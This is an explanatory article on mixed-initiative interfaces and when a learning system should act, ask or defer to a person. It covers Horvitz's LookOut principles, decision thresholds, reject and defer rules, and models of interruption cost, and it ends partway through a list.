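# Mixed-initiative interfaces and deciding when a learning system should ask a human

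## Horvitz's twelve principles and the choice between acting, asking and waiting

In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the system may take the next step in a shared task. LookOut is an early and well-documented example. Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research built it in the late 1990s to run on top of Microsoft Outlook, the email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut read the subject line and text and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting or look at the calendar. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If the probability was moderate, it asked whether the user wanted help. If the probability was high, it opened the calendar and filled in as much of an appointment as it could, for the user to correct and save.

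Any system that works for a person needs an asking policy, a rule for whether, when and what to ask, even if the rule is never to ask. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in May 1999, Horvitz treated this rule as a decision under uncertainty and proposed twelve design principles around it. LookOut had already made its debut in a Microsoft television commercial in the summer of 1998, according to the web page for his essay *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* (Horvitz, 1999).

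### Agents against direct manipulation

Horvitz's paper was a reply to a debate between Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland about how much a computer should do without a command. They debated at two conferences in 1997. Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests and act on them unprompted. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both events.

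Shneiderman objected that agents deprive users of predictability and control, and with them responsibility for the result. He pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who cannot tell what an automatic system will do tend to turn it off, including in emergencies when it might have helped. He also disliked software that poses as a person, which he thought misled designers and users alike. The conference organisers (CHI 97, 1997) summarised his position in a press release as the view that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, and that direct manipulation provides both.

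Maes answered that the computer was no longer a closed system in which files stayed where their owner had put them. The web changed constantly, its users had little training, and they had more and more to keep track of. She argued that people in that position delegate, just as she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. One of her group's agents, Letizia, read ahead along the links of a web page and pointed out pages that matched the user's interests. Asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes replied that she had kept to applications where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm. That concession makes the case for acting depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

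Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the debate's billing suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and imagined one highlighting promising regions in Shneiderman's film browser. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms as long as they worked out of sight, like an engine controller, and kept the visible behaviour predictable. When an audience member asked whether a fused "Shneider-Maes" was coming, Shneiderman said only that the debate would move on.

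In September 1999, in *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, Horvitz called for a "creative integration" of direct manipulation and automated services. In the principles paper he blamed the trouble with agents on poor guesses about what users want, neglect of the costs and benefits of acting, bad timing, and too few ways for the user to steer the automation or repair its output. He also insisted that designers should not use clever inference to make up for a bad interface. Maes had already proposed combining direct manipulation with automation. Horvitz added a rule for deciding, case by case, whether the software or the user should make the next move.

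The term "mixed-initiative" is much older than Horvitz's principles. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace its first known use to Jaime Carbonell in 1970, in connection with SCHOLAR, a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. Carbonell described the program in *AI in CAI* (1970), and the term also appears in the title of his doctoral thesis, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues* (1970). Later definitions differ. Marti Hearst, introducing the 1999 collection by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, described a flexible strategy in which human and computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. Jiang and Arkin, writing about robots, more strictly require that each party have the authority to seize control from the other. LookOut would not meet that requirement, because it could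 open a calendar without being asked but could not overrule its user.

### Value and uncertainty

Principle 1 is that automation should offer real value over what users can do by direct manipulation. Without LookOut, a user who wanted to enter a meeting had to find the right button or menu, open the calendar, search for the day, type the times and add a subject. LookOut did all this by itself or after a single interaction. Even when it guessed wrong, it usually left the user near the right place in the calendar.

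Under Principle 2, designers should take account of uncertainty about the user's goals. For example, an email that mentions Thursday may or may not be an invitation. Horvitz's team therefore used a text classifier, a linear support vector machine, which learns from examples how strongly each feature of a text points to one category or the other. They initially trained it on about 1,000 messages, half relevant to the calendar and half not. For each new message it produced a probability instead of a yes or no, so the system could ask the user when the probability was neither high nor low.

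Principle 4 is to choose an action in light of its costs, its benefits and the uncertainty. Horvitz does this with expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. As an invented example on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1, suppose that filling in an appointment is worth 1 to a user who wanted one and 0.2 to a user who did not. Asking first is worth 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, and doing nothing is worth 0.1 and 1. If the probability that the user wants an appointment is 0.5, acting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Asking has 0.7 and doing nothing has 0.55, so LookOut should ask. At a probability of 0.9, it should act, because acting has 0.92 and asking has 0.78. At 0.1, it should do nothing. Between these probabilities there are thresholds at which two options have equal expected utility, and LookOut could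 choose an option by comparing a message's probability with the thresholds.

With the same numbers, if LookOut could learn what the user wanted without asking, it would act for the user who wanted an appointment, leave the other alone, and score 1 either way. Its best guess scores 0.6 on average. The difference of 0.4 is the value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to improve the decision before subtracting the cost of interruption. The cost of interruption is the time, disruption or annoyance that a question causes at a given moment. It averages 0.3 here, so asking has a net gain of 0.1. In 1999 Horvitz combined the two quantities instead of calculating them separately. He gave dialogue one utility for a user who has the goal and another for a user who does not, and each includes both the benefit of the answer and the cost of interruption.

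Principle 8 is to match the precision of the service to the uncertainty, doing less but doing it correctly. LookOut tried to infer an exact date and time from a message, taking into account when it was written, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. If the text was too vague for that, LookOut chose the most relevant day, week or month. For a message that mentioned some time next week, it displayed the whole week and the user picked the slot. This is a fourth option alongside acting fully, asking and staying silent, and it is useful because a correct partial answer leaves the user with no question to answer and nothing to undo.

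### Attention and timing

Under principle 3, a system should consider the user's attention when timing a service or alert, and weigh the gain from waiting for a less distracting moment. An offer to schedule a meeting is of little use to someone who has read only one line of a long email. LookOut therefore waited for a time that depended on the message's length, based on a model of how long users spend on a message before turning to the calendar.

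The utilities also depend on the user's attention and circumstances, so the same email with the same probability can justify action at one moment and not at another. Horvitz noted that unwanted help does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the system should then require a higher probability before acting. A large screen lowers the required probability, because a needless calendar window covers less of what the user is looking at. A user in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, which also lowers the required probability.

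Some guesses will be wrong, so under Principle 7 designers should limit the trouble they cause, with sensible time-outs and natural ways to refuse. If the user ignored LookOut's question, the program waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A user could also decline aloud with "not now", "nah" or "go away", or close the message. This is one of the more useful principles for an asking policy, because the burden of a needless question depends heavily on how much work it takes to ignore.

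### Asking, invoking and dismissing

Principle 5 is to use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, while taking into account that needless questions bother the user. LookOut asked whether the user wanted to see the calendar or create an appointment. This uncertainty was key because the answer determined whether the rest of the analysis was worth running. LookOut left the details for the user to correct on the screen. A clarifying question usually asks for something missing from a request, but LookOut's user had made no request, so its question was about whether there was a task at all.

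Horvitz's sixth principle, that users should be able to start and stop an automated service directly, gave Shneiderman much of what he wanted. Users need this control because the system will sometimes fail to offer help that they want. LookOut always kept an icon in the Windows system tray, and clicking it ran the analysis on the current message. Users could also switch the automation off and keep only the icon. In this manual mode, LookOut could show a red check mark on the icon whenever it would have acted in an automated mode, and hovering over the icon showed a summary of what it would have done. This is a simple way to let people learn how an agent behaves before they trust it. Users could also set the two thresholds for asking and acting themselves, or state how much they valued each outcome and let LookOut compute the thresholds.

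LookOut met the demand for control better than the demand for predictability. Users could always overrule LookOut, but they could not easily tell from reading an email whether the classifier would give it a probability of 0.6 or 0.8, and so whether the program would ask a question or present a finished appointment.

Principle 10 calls for socially appropriate behaviour that matches what people expect of a benevolent assistant. Horvitz's model was a courteous butler, who occasionally makes a useful suggestion and withdraws when his employer is too busy even to reply. LookOut applied this idea in one of its modes through an animated character that appeared, spoke its question aloud, listened for the answer and nodded when the user refused. It stayed longer if it heard the user say "hmmm". Shneiderman had called this kind of character a mistake, citing Microsoft's failed social interface BOB,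 and Maes had agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. LookOut also worked without the character, through ordinary dialogue boxes, which can still be tactful, and tact is the useful part of the principle.

### Refining, remembering and learning

Principle 9 is that users should have efficient ways to refine what the agent has produced. LookOut presented every appointment as a draft in the normal Outlook form, where the user edited its guesses and saved the result. The design draws on both sides of the 1997 debate, since the agent does the tedious part and the user finishes the job by direct manipulation. It also makes asking a question beforehand less useful, because a wrong result is easier to fix.

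Principle 11 is that a system should keep a working memory of recent interactions, so that users can refer naturally to things they and the system have just dealt with. It is the only principle for which Horvitz gives no LookOut example, but a user who had just saved an appointment might want to say "move that to Friday" without explaining what "that" was. A system without this memory has to ask questions that the user has already answered.

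Principle 12 is to keep learning by observation. LookOut did this without asking users questions. It continued to collect messages as it ran. If the user opened the calendar or a scheduling tool within a set time of reading an email, LookOut stored that email as relevant to scheduling, along with how long the user had taken to do so. Users could set a timetable for retraining its models of their goals and timing.

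### The evidence behind the principles

Horvitz supported the principles with a working prototype and some timing measurements. His team modified LookOut to record how long "several users" spent on a message before invoking the scheduling service by hand, and he published the curve for one of them. The data support only the claim that people wait longer before scheduling from longer messages, though not in direct proportion to length. They do not show whether anyone worked faster, made fewer mistakes or felt less harried with LookOut than without it.

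The paper contains no controlled comparison of that kind. It also doesn't report the classifier's error rate or how often users accepted LookOut's offers, and Horvitz does not explain where the default utilities came from. Shneiderman had closed his side of the debate by pleading with researchers to report on real users doing real tasks, and by that standard LookOut was only a demonstration. The expected-utility argument is stronger because it is a matter of logic and holds for whatever utilities one puts in. The twelve principles are design advice from an experienced builder. Horvitz wrote that they "show promise", but *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of search through dialogue, calls them principles that mixed-initiative systems "must follow", which nothing in the 1999 paper justifies.

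### Two reasons to ask

LookOut asked questions only to decide what to do with the email on the screen. A system can also ask in order to improve a model. The person's answer is then stored as a label, a training example, and its value depends on how much it improves the model's later decisions.

The question that helps most with the current task may not be the one that teaches the system most. Suppose a newsletter full of event dates arrives every Monday, and the classifier estimates a 0.1 probability that the user wants to schedule something from it. Judged on today's issue alone, LookOut should do nothing. But asking once whether the user ever schedules events from the newsletter could correct the estimate for every later issue. With an email about a cousin's wedding abroad, a question may save the user real trouble now but teach the model almost nothing, because no similar message will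 arrive for years. A policy based only on the current task or only on learning would miss one of these questions.

LookOut avoided the second kind of question by watching what the user did. This took no effort from the user, but LookOut could learn only what the user's behaviour revealed. If someone read an invitation and settled the date by telephone, nothing appeared in the calendar, and LookOut could easily have stored the message as irrelevant. The alternative is active learning, in which the system chooses examples for a person to label. It can choose the cases it is least certain about, but each request interrupts the person. The person interrupted may not be the one who benefits. Labelling examples for LookOut would have trained the user's own assistant, whereas someone who labels data for a model with many users is mostly helping other people.

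Labels can be comparisons as well as yes-or-no answers. To teach a system how good a piece of writing or a whole course of action is, a trainer can show a person two outputs and ask which is better. From many such answers, a developer can train a reward model, which stands in for the people who made the comparisons by scoring the system's behaviour during further training. Nobody's appointment depends on any single comparison, and its whole value lies in what it adds to the reward model. The expected-utility sum for one email covers one user and one decision, so it can't measure that value.

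## Setting the probabilities at which to act, ask or do nothing

For a single email and a single user, expected utility is enough to determine exactly when LookOut should act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz starts with a system that can only act or do nothing, then adds the option of asking.

### Acting or doing nothing

Let G stand for the user's goal of scheduling something from the message, and A for LookOut's action of opening the calendar and filling in an appointment. The sign ¬ means "not". The choice has four possible outcomes, and Horvitz gives each a utility between 0 and 1:

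- u(A,G) is the utility of acting when the user has the goal.
- u(A,¬G) is the utility of acting when the user does not have it.
- u(¬A,G) is the utility of doing nothing when the user has the goal.
- u(¬A,¬G) is the utility of doing nothing when the user does not have it.

Horvitz writes p(G|E) for the probability that the user has the goal, given evidence E such as the words of the message. With p as shorthand for it, the two expected utilities are

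acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

doing nothing: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Plotted against p, each of these is a straight line. The line for acting starts at u(A,¬G) on the left, where p is 0, and rises to u(A,G) on the right, where p is 1. The line for doing nothing falls from u(¬A,¬G) to u(¬A,G). They cross at the threshold probability p*. LookOut should act above it and do nothing below it. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives

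p* = W / (W + M)

where W = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) is the harm of acting for a user who didn't want it, and M = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) is the harm of failing a user who did. If the two harms are equal, p* is 0.5. If a needless appointment is nine times as bad as a missed one, p* is 0.9.

### Adding the question

Asking, which Horvitz calls dialog (D), has two utilities of its own. For a user who has the goal it is u(D,G), typically a little lower than u(A,G), because the user has to answer before getting what he or she wanted anyway. For a user without the goal it is u(D,¬G), typically higher than u(A,¬G), because declining an offer is less trouble than clearing away an unwanted calendar. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting, and it can lie above both of the others in the middle of the graph. Where it does, there are two thresholds instead of one:

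lower threshold = (u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)) / (u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G) + u(D,G) − u(¬A,G))

upper threshold = (u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)) / (u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G) + u(A,G) − u(D,G))

LookOut should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. Both formulas have the same form as the one for p*, with asking in place of either acting or doing nothing.

The following utilities are invented for illustration. The last column is for a user who doesn't want an appointment and is also busy with something else.

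| | Wants an appointment | Doesn't want one | Doesn't want one, and is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the user who isn't busy, the harm is 0.8 for a needless appointment and 0.7 for a missed one, so acting and doing nothing are equally good at p* = 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.533. Asking is best between the lower threshold, 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and the upper one, 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714. At p*, asking is worth 0.753 and the other two options are each worth 0.627.

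For the busy user p* rises to 0.588, and the range in which asking is best shrinks to 0.545–0.667, about a third of its former width. LookOut now asks only at a higher probability than before, but acts without asking at a lower one. Interrupting this user does much more harm, so above 0.667 risking a mistake is better than asking. Someone adjusting the thresholds by hand for a busy day might well raise both, which would be wrong for the upper one with these utilities.

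If u(D,¬G) falls further, to 0.2, asking is never best. The formulas then give a lower threshold of 0.615 and an upper one of 0.5, which leaves no range between them. On the graph, the higher of the lines for acting and doing nothing at each p forms a V. Its lowest point is at p*, where both options have an expected utility of 0.588. Lowering u(D,¬G) pulls down the left end of the asking line while its right end stays at 0.8. When u(D,¬G) is 0.2, the asking line is at 0.553 at p*, below the bottom of the V. It is also below the line for doing nothing at the far left and the line for acting at the far right, and because all the lines are straight, it stays below the V everywhere in between. With these figures, the asking range disappears once u(D,¬G) falls below about 0.286. LookOut should then return to the single threshold p*, even when it is quite unsure what the user wants.

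### Where the probability comes from

These thresholds are only useful if p is right. LookOut estimated p with its text classifier, the linear support vector machine. The patent on the method, Horvitz (2003), *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action*, gives more detail on the email features the classifier could use. Developers could seed it with phrases typical of scheduling, such as "let's meet", and it could also use the email's header. For example, a message about a meeting is more likely to lead to an appointment if a manager sends it to one person than if it goes to a large group.

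The classifier's first training set was split evenly between relevant and irrelevant messages. This is a sensible way to teach it the difference, but invitations probably make up less than half of most people's mail, so a model trained this way can overstate the probability that a message is relevant. This is an inference from the training set. Horvitz does not report such an error, mention a correction, or compare the estimated probabilities with what users went on to do.

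We can calculate the size of the error if we assume that the classifier's probabilities are accurate for a half-and-half mixture and that messages of each kind look the same in the training set and in the user's inbox. Suppose only one message in ten is relevant. The odds that a message is relevant are then one ninth of what the classifier's estimate implies. An estimate of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 9 and the corrected probability is about 0.31. With the utilities of the user who isn't busy, LookOut would fill in an appointment because 0.8 is above the 0.714 threshold for acting. It should have done nothing, because at 0.31 the expected utility of acting is only 0.45, compared with 0.78 for doing nothing.

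The developers could fix this by correcting the probabilities or by moving the thresholds. In the same example, the thresholds for the uncorrected estimate would have to be 0.84 for asking and 0.96 for acting. LookOut also stored the user's own messages as relevant or irrelevant. Retraining on them should have helped over time, because it would bring the mix of relevant and irrelevant messages in the training data closer to the real one.

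### Where the utilities come from

LookOut's users could keep the default utilities, state their own or set the two thresholds directly. In the patent, Horvitz gives an example with thresholds set at 0.4 and 0.7, where LookOut asks the user about a message with a probability of 0.6. A user who can't tolerate mistakes might raise the upper threshold to over 0.9. One who has come to trust the system and is tired of confirming its suggestions might set it at 0.7.

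These utilities are hard to estimate. Few people could say whether an unwanted calendar window has a utility of 0.2 or 0.3 for them, yet the formulas give a precise threshold whatever values are entered. Horvitz points out that designers and users who choose thresholds directly are still assuming utilities implicitly. An upper threshold of 0.9, for example, implies that the harm that asking prevents for a user who doesn't want the appointment is nine times the trouble it causes a user who does. At 0.7, the ratio is about 2.3.

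The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone's implicit utilities are good ones. Any two thresholds in the right order, even ones picked at random, are consistent with some set of utilities. The argument shows only that designers can't avoid the trade-off by refusing to put numbers on it.

Two features of the mathematics do more to weaken the objection. The thresholds depend only on ratios, so nobody has to state a utility on an absolute scale. A user can more easily say how many needless confirmations would be as annoying as one unwanted appointment. Moderate errors in a threshold also do little harm, because the options are worth nearly the same close to it. If the right upper threshold is 0.714 and a designer sets it at 0.8, LookOut will sometimes ask when it should have acted, but with the utilities above it never loses more than 0.06 in expected utility on a message. Using the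 uncorrected probability in the previous example lost more than five times as much. For a system like LookOut, then, checking the classifier was probably more urgent than refining the utilities.

Stating utilities still has an advantage over setting thresholds by hand. When the user's activity changes, a system that knows the utilities can update the one that depends on that activity and recompute both thresholds, whereas someone has to move thresholds set by hand. Updating that utility requires an estimate of how disruptive an interruption would be at that moment, which researchers have since tried to measure. Thresholds set by hand also don't determine p*, which can lie anywhere between them. A user who has chosen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 hasn't told LookOut what to do at a probability of 0.55 when it can't ask.

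### Chow's reject rule

The idea of handing uncertain cases to a person is older than LookOut and comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that classifies items such as printed characters can reject doubtful ones. Highleyman (1962) assigned a fixed loss to every error, a smaller fixed loss to every rejection and no loss to a correct answer, a scheme that later became standard. He credited the general solution to earlier work by Chow, who gave the optimal rule and its consequences in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

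If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection, meaning referral to a person, has a loss of c, a machine that chooses the most probable class has an expected loss equal to the probability that this class is wrong. It should refer the case when that probability is at least c, which is when its confidence in the class is at most 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for two classes. If c is 0.2, the machine predicts yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, predicts no when it is below 0.2, and refers the case when it is from 0.2 to 0.8.

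This is a special case of Horvitz's thresholds. If both correct outcomes have a utility of 1, both kinds of mistake have 0, and a question has 1 − c whatever the user wants, his formulas give a lower threshold of c and an upper one of 1 − c. The asking range disappears when c reaches 0.5, as it did for the busy user. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains this limit by noting that guessing at random between two classes loses 0.5 on average, so it makes no sense to refer a case if the referral loses more than that.

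Chow's version is simpler because it needs only one number, but it treats a needless appointment and a missed one as equally bad, and a question as an equal burden on everybody. Both restrictions can be lifted. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for losses in general, so a case goes to a person once the expected loss of the machine's answer reaches the cost of rejection, c. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), that cost can differ from case to case, so the confidence the machine needs to answer differs too. This is close to Horvitz's proposal that thresholds should depend on the user's circumstances. Hendrickx and colleagues note, however, that most research assumes a constant cost.

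Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, and in practice they are estimates. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore prefer Tortorella's method, which sets the threshold from the true and false positives that a classifier produces on data. They also describe ways to calibrate the scores, or to use different thresholds for different kinds of case when the scores are more reliable for some than for others. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the exact probability isn't needed. With c at 0.2, probabilities of yes of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. They train one classifier to decide whether the probability is above 0.8 and another to decide whether it is above 0.2, by weighting false positives and false negatives differently in training. A case judged above 0.2 but not above 0.8 goes to a person. LookOut could have used the same method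 with its own two thresholds.

These thresholds don't account for a message unlike any in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish rejection for ambiguity, where the evidence points both ways, from rejection for novelty, where the case is too far from the training examples for the model's answer to be reliable. A probability in the middle of the range suggests ambiguity. A novel message, such as one in a language missing from the training set, may get a probability of 0.05 or 0.95 that the training data doesn't support, and LookOut would then do nothing or act without asking. One remedy is a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data before passing it to the classifier.

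Another approach in the literature on rejection avoids setting costs by limiting how often the machine may refer a case. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that finds the best classifier within set limits on rejection rates. This may suit an office where one person has time for fifty referrals a day. But Horvitz's reply applies here too, because a limit of fifty implies that the fifty-first question costs more than it is worth. The limit also doesn't adapt, so it allows questions that aren't worth asking when there are few doubtful cases and blocks some useful ones when there are many.

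### When the person may be wrong

LookOut's users were the best authority on whether they wanted an appointment, so the system could take their answers as correct. A radiologist reading an X-ray or a moderator judging a post can be wrong. With a fixed cost c for a referral, Chow's rule does not distinguish cases the person will get right from those the person will probably get wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the fixed penalty for asking with a penalty for the expert's errors. In their system, a classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector decides for each case whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The system is penalized for the mistakes of whichever one answers. When all mistakes carry the same penalty and asking carries none, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to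 be right as the classifier. If asking about case x adds a penalty c(x), the system should defer only when the classifier's confidence is no higher than the expert's probability of being right minus c(x). With an expert who is never wrong and a constant penalty for asking, this reduces to Chow's rule.

Suppose a classifier is 85% sure of its reading of an X-ray, and asking a radiologist carries a penalty of 0.1. Under Chow's rule it refers the case, because 0.85 is below 0.9. But if the radiologist is right about such images only 90% of the time, the classifier should answer by itself, because referring the case scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is less than 0.85. It should refer the case if the radiologist knows something from the patient's record that the classifier can't see, and is therefore nearly always right.

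The simplest way to build such a system is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this wastes the classifier's capacity. In their example, there are two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on both groups may fit neither well, so it would do better to learn only the cases that the expert won't handle. They therefore train one model that treats "defer" as an extra class.

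Two experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. In the first, the simulated expert recognised five of the categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. With only 2,000 training images, the joint method was right 70.1% of the time, against 62.3% for the method that trains two models and compares them. In the second, the simulated expert gave answers drawn from those of about fifty real annotators per image and was right 95.2% of the time. The joint method reached 96.3%, while the comparison method reached 95.1%, no better than asking the expert about every image.

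The joint method also asked more often, deferring on 48% of the images against 21% for the comparison method. Per hundred images, it avoided about 1.2 errors but asked about 28 extra questions. Mozannar and Sontag set no penalty for asking in this experiment. On these figures, the extra questions would stop being worthwhile if the penalty for each exceeded about 4% of the penalty for an error. Even a small penalty could therefore reverse the ranking, although a joint model trained with that penalty would presumably also ask less.

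In their test on hate speech, the classifier flagged harmless tweets more often when they were written in African-American English, with a gap in false positive rates of 0.226. The simulated expert was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet and had a gap of only 0.03, but when the method that compares confidences combined the two, the gap grew to 0.449. This can happen because the rule counts only the total number of errors and ignores who is affected by them.

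The 2020 method also assumes a single, fixed expert. Later papers, including *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), relax that assumption.

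## Estimating what an interruption costs

In the invented example for LookOut, asking was the best choice over a much narrower range when the user was busy. To adjust its own thresholds this way, a system has to estimate how likely the user is to be busy and how much a question would disrupt a busy user.

### The formula

Horvitz and his colleagues combined the two estimates in the expected cost of interruption. In 2003 Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, wrote it as

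ECI(Dᵢ) = Σⱼ p(Aⱼ|E) × u(Dᵢ, Aⱼ)

Dᵢ is a kind of disruption, such as a phone call. Each Aⱼ is a state of attention the user might be in, and p(Aⱼ|E) is its probability given the evidence E, such as recent typing or a meeting in the calendar. The cost of that disruption to a user in that state is u(Dᵢ, Aⱼ), so here a larger u is worse. The system multiplies each state's probability by its cost and adds up the results.

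Suppose a question costs someone 2 dollars when busy and 1 dollar when not. If there is a 30% chance that the person is busy, the expected cost is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.30 dollars. At 80%, it is 1.80 dollars. If the answer is worth 1.50 dollars, the system should ask in the first case but not in the second, and it breaks even at a 50% chance.

The Notification Platform, an early system that decided when and how to show people alerts, distinguished about fifteen states of attention, including driving, sleeping and "high-focus solo activity". It computed a separate cost for each kind of interruption. In one example, a phone call had the highest cost, followed by a pager. A small on-screen alert with a chime had a higher cost than a large silent one, so a system may be able to make a question less disruptive by turning off the sound.

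Users set the costs by saying how many dollars they would pay to avoid each disruption in each state. Medical decision analysts had used willingness to pay in the same way, and Horvitz and Apacible found that users were comfortable with it. The probabilities were harder to estimate, and in the first versions of the Notification Platform, the researchers built the probability model by hand.

### Learning from video

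Horvitz and Apacible built the Interruption Workbench to learn the probabilities from data. While a person worked, it recorded the application in use, typing and mouse activity, switches between programs, and signs that a task was finished, such as sending a message. It also read meetings from the calendar and used a microphone to detect conversation. One camera tracked whether the person was looking at the screen, and another filmed over the person's shoulder.

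Afterwards the person watched the video and marked when the cost of interrupting them changed between low, medium and high. They could assign each level a dollar value for each kind of interruption, or skip the levels and set the cost directly with a slider. The software divided the sessions into two-second intervals and trained a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another, to estimate the probability of each level from the recorded events.

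Horvitz and Apacible reported detailed results for two people, each recorded for five hours. The table shows how often the models picked the right level.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common level | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Computer activity only | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| All signals | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Model trained on the other person | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Model trained on three people together | 0.55 | 0.66 |

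Computer activity alone gave more than half of the improvement over guessing, which matters because few office computers had cameras and microphones then. A model trained on one person did worse than guessing when tested on the other. Training on three people helped, but they included the person being tested, so this result doesn't show how well such a model would work for someone it wasn't trained on.

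Even the personal models would probably be less accurate in use than in this test, because Horvitz and Apacible drew the test pieces at random from the same sessions as the training pieces. Person 1 changed level 202 times in about five hours, or about once every minute and a half, and almost every test piece had near neighbours in the training data. A test on data from a different day would have been harder.

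A model can also pick the right level and still get the cost wrong, because the formula uses all the probabilities. A model that is 51% sure of "high" gives quite a different expected cost from one that is 95% sure, though both pick "high". Horvitz and Apacible didn't report whether the probabilities were accurate, and they didn't compare the dollar values with anything people actually paid or did.

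### BusyBody and its probes

Filming people and having them label the video takes a lot of work. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) describes a program that collected the labels while people worked. It used probes, which are pop-up questions that ask users to report their current state as data for a model. Each probe arrived with the sound of a gently strummed harp and had two main buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". Smaller buttons let users add how long they had been in that state. If the user did nothing for 60 seconds, the probe disappeared.

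The researchers told participants to choose "Busy" when they would rather hold back messages for a while, even ones that might be important. BusyBody recorded people as busy if they didn't answer a probe while using the computer or talking.

BusyBody combined the answers with a log of computer activity, calendar entries, the time and day, the user's location inferred from wireless signals, and whether the user was speaking. Four people at Microsoft used it for several weeks. The researchers trained a model for each person on 80% of their cases and tested it on the rest.

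| Participant | Work | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program manager | 2,365 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Lead of a software team | 789 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Software developer | 1,449 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Software developer | 470 | 0.71 |

The two people with the most cases had the most accurate models, but four people are too few to tell whether more data helped. Horvitz and colleagues didn't report how often each participant was busy. If the program manager was busy in 80% of cases, always guessing "busy" would score 0.80, and the model's 0.87 would be a modest improvement.

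The application in use, the day of the week and the time of day were among the ten most informative signals for all four people, though their ranking differed from person to person. The most informative signal was the application in use for three of them, and the number of different windows visited in the previous five minutes for the program manager.

BusyBody could convert its probabilities into expected costs in dollars if users put a price on being interrupted when busy and when free. One participant set the cost at one dollar when busy and nothing when free, so the expected cost in dollars equaled the probability that the participant was busy.

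In interviews, participants called the probes "somewhat annoying", although they stayed friendly towards the program. The problem is circular, because a system has to interrupt people to learn when interruptions are disruptive. Some of those interruptions have to come at bad moments, since a model trained only on quiet moments would not learn to recognize busy ones. Users could limit the number of probes per hour or silence them for an hour or a day, but they were presumably most likely to silence them when busy, which deprived the model of the data it most needed. Counting unanswered probes as "busy" recovers some of this data but mislabels anyone who didn't notice the probe.

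The Workbench avoided the circularity by collecting labels after the work was over, but users then had to watch video of themselves and judge in hindsight. As a compromise, Horvitz and colleagues had also designed BusyBody to start each new user with a ready-made model and give more weight to a personal model as cases accumulate. A 2008 field study of BusyBody compared policies for choosing which probes to send.

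### Measuring the time it takes to resume

Resumption lag, the time a person takes to get back to a task after an interruption, is a more objective measure than asking people how busy they are, which relies on their judgment. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on displays for voice assistants, summarises one explanation for the delay: a suspended goal fades from memory while attention is elsewhere, and the person has to retrieve it.

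In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (2006), Iqbal and Bailey tested whether the structure of a task could predict this lag. Twelve people edited short videos, planned routes on a map and corrected documents. At chosen boundaries between subtasks, such as after the last edit to a clip and before adding transitions, a window covered their work and presented a stock-trading decision that took about 20 seconds. The lag was the time between the window closing and the person's first action in the original task. Each person was interrupted 30 times, and 337 measurements remained after Iqbal and Bailey removed errors and outliers.

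They started with seven features of each boundary and found that three predicted the lag best:

- the level of the boundary, meaning how deep it lies in the task's hierarchy of steps and smaller steps
- how much the person has to keep in mind across it
- how difficult the next subtask is, from moving the mouse to mental arithmetic

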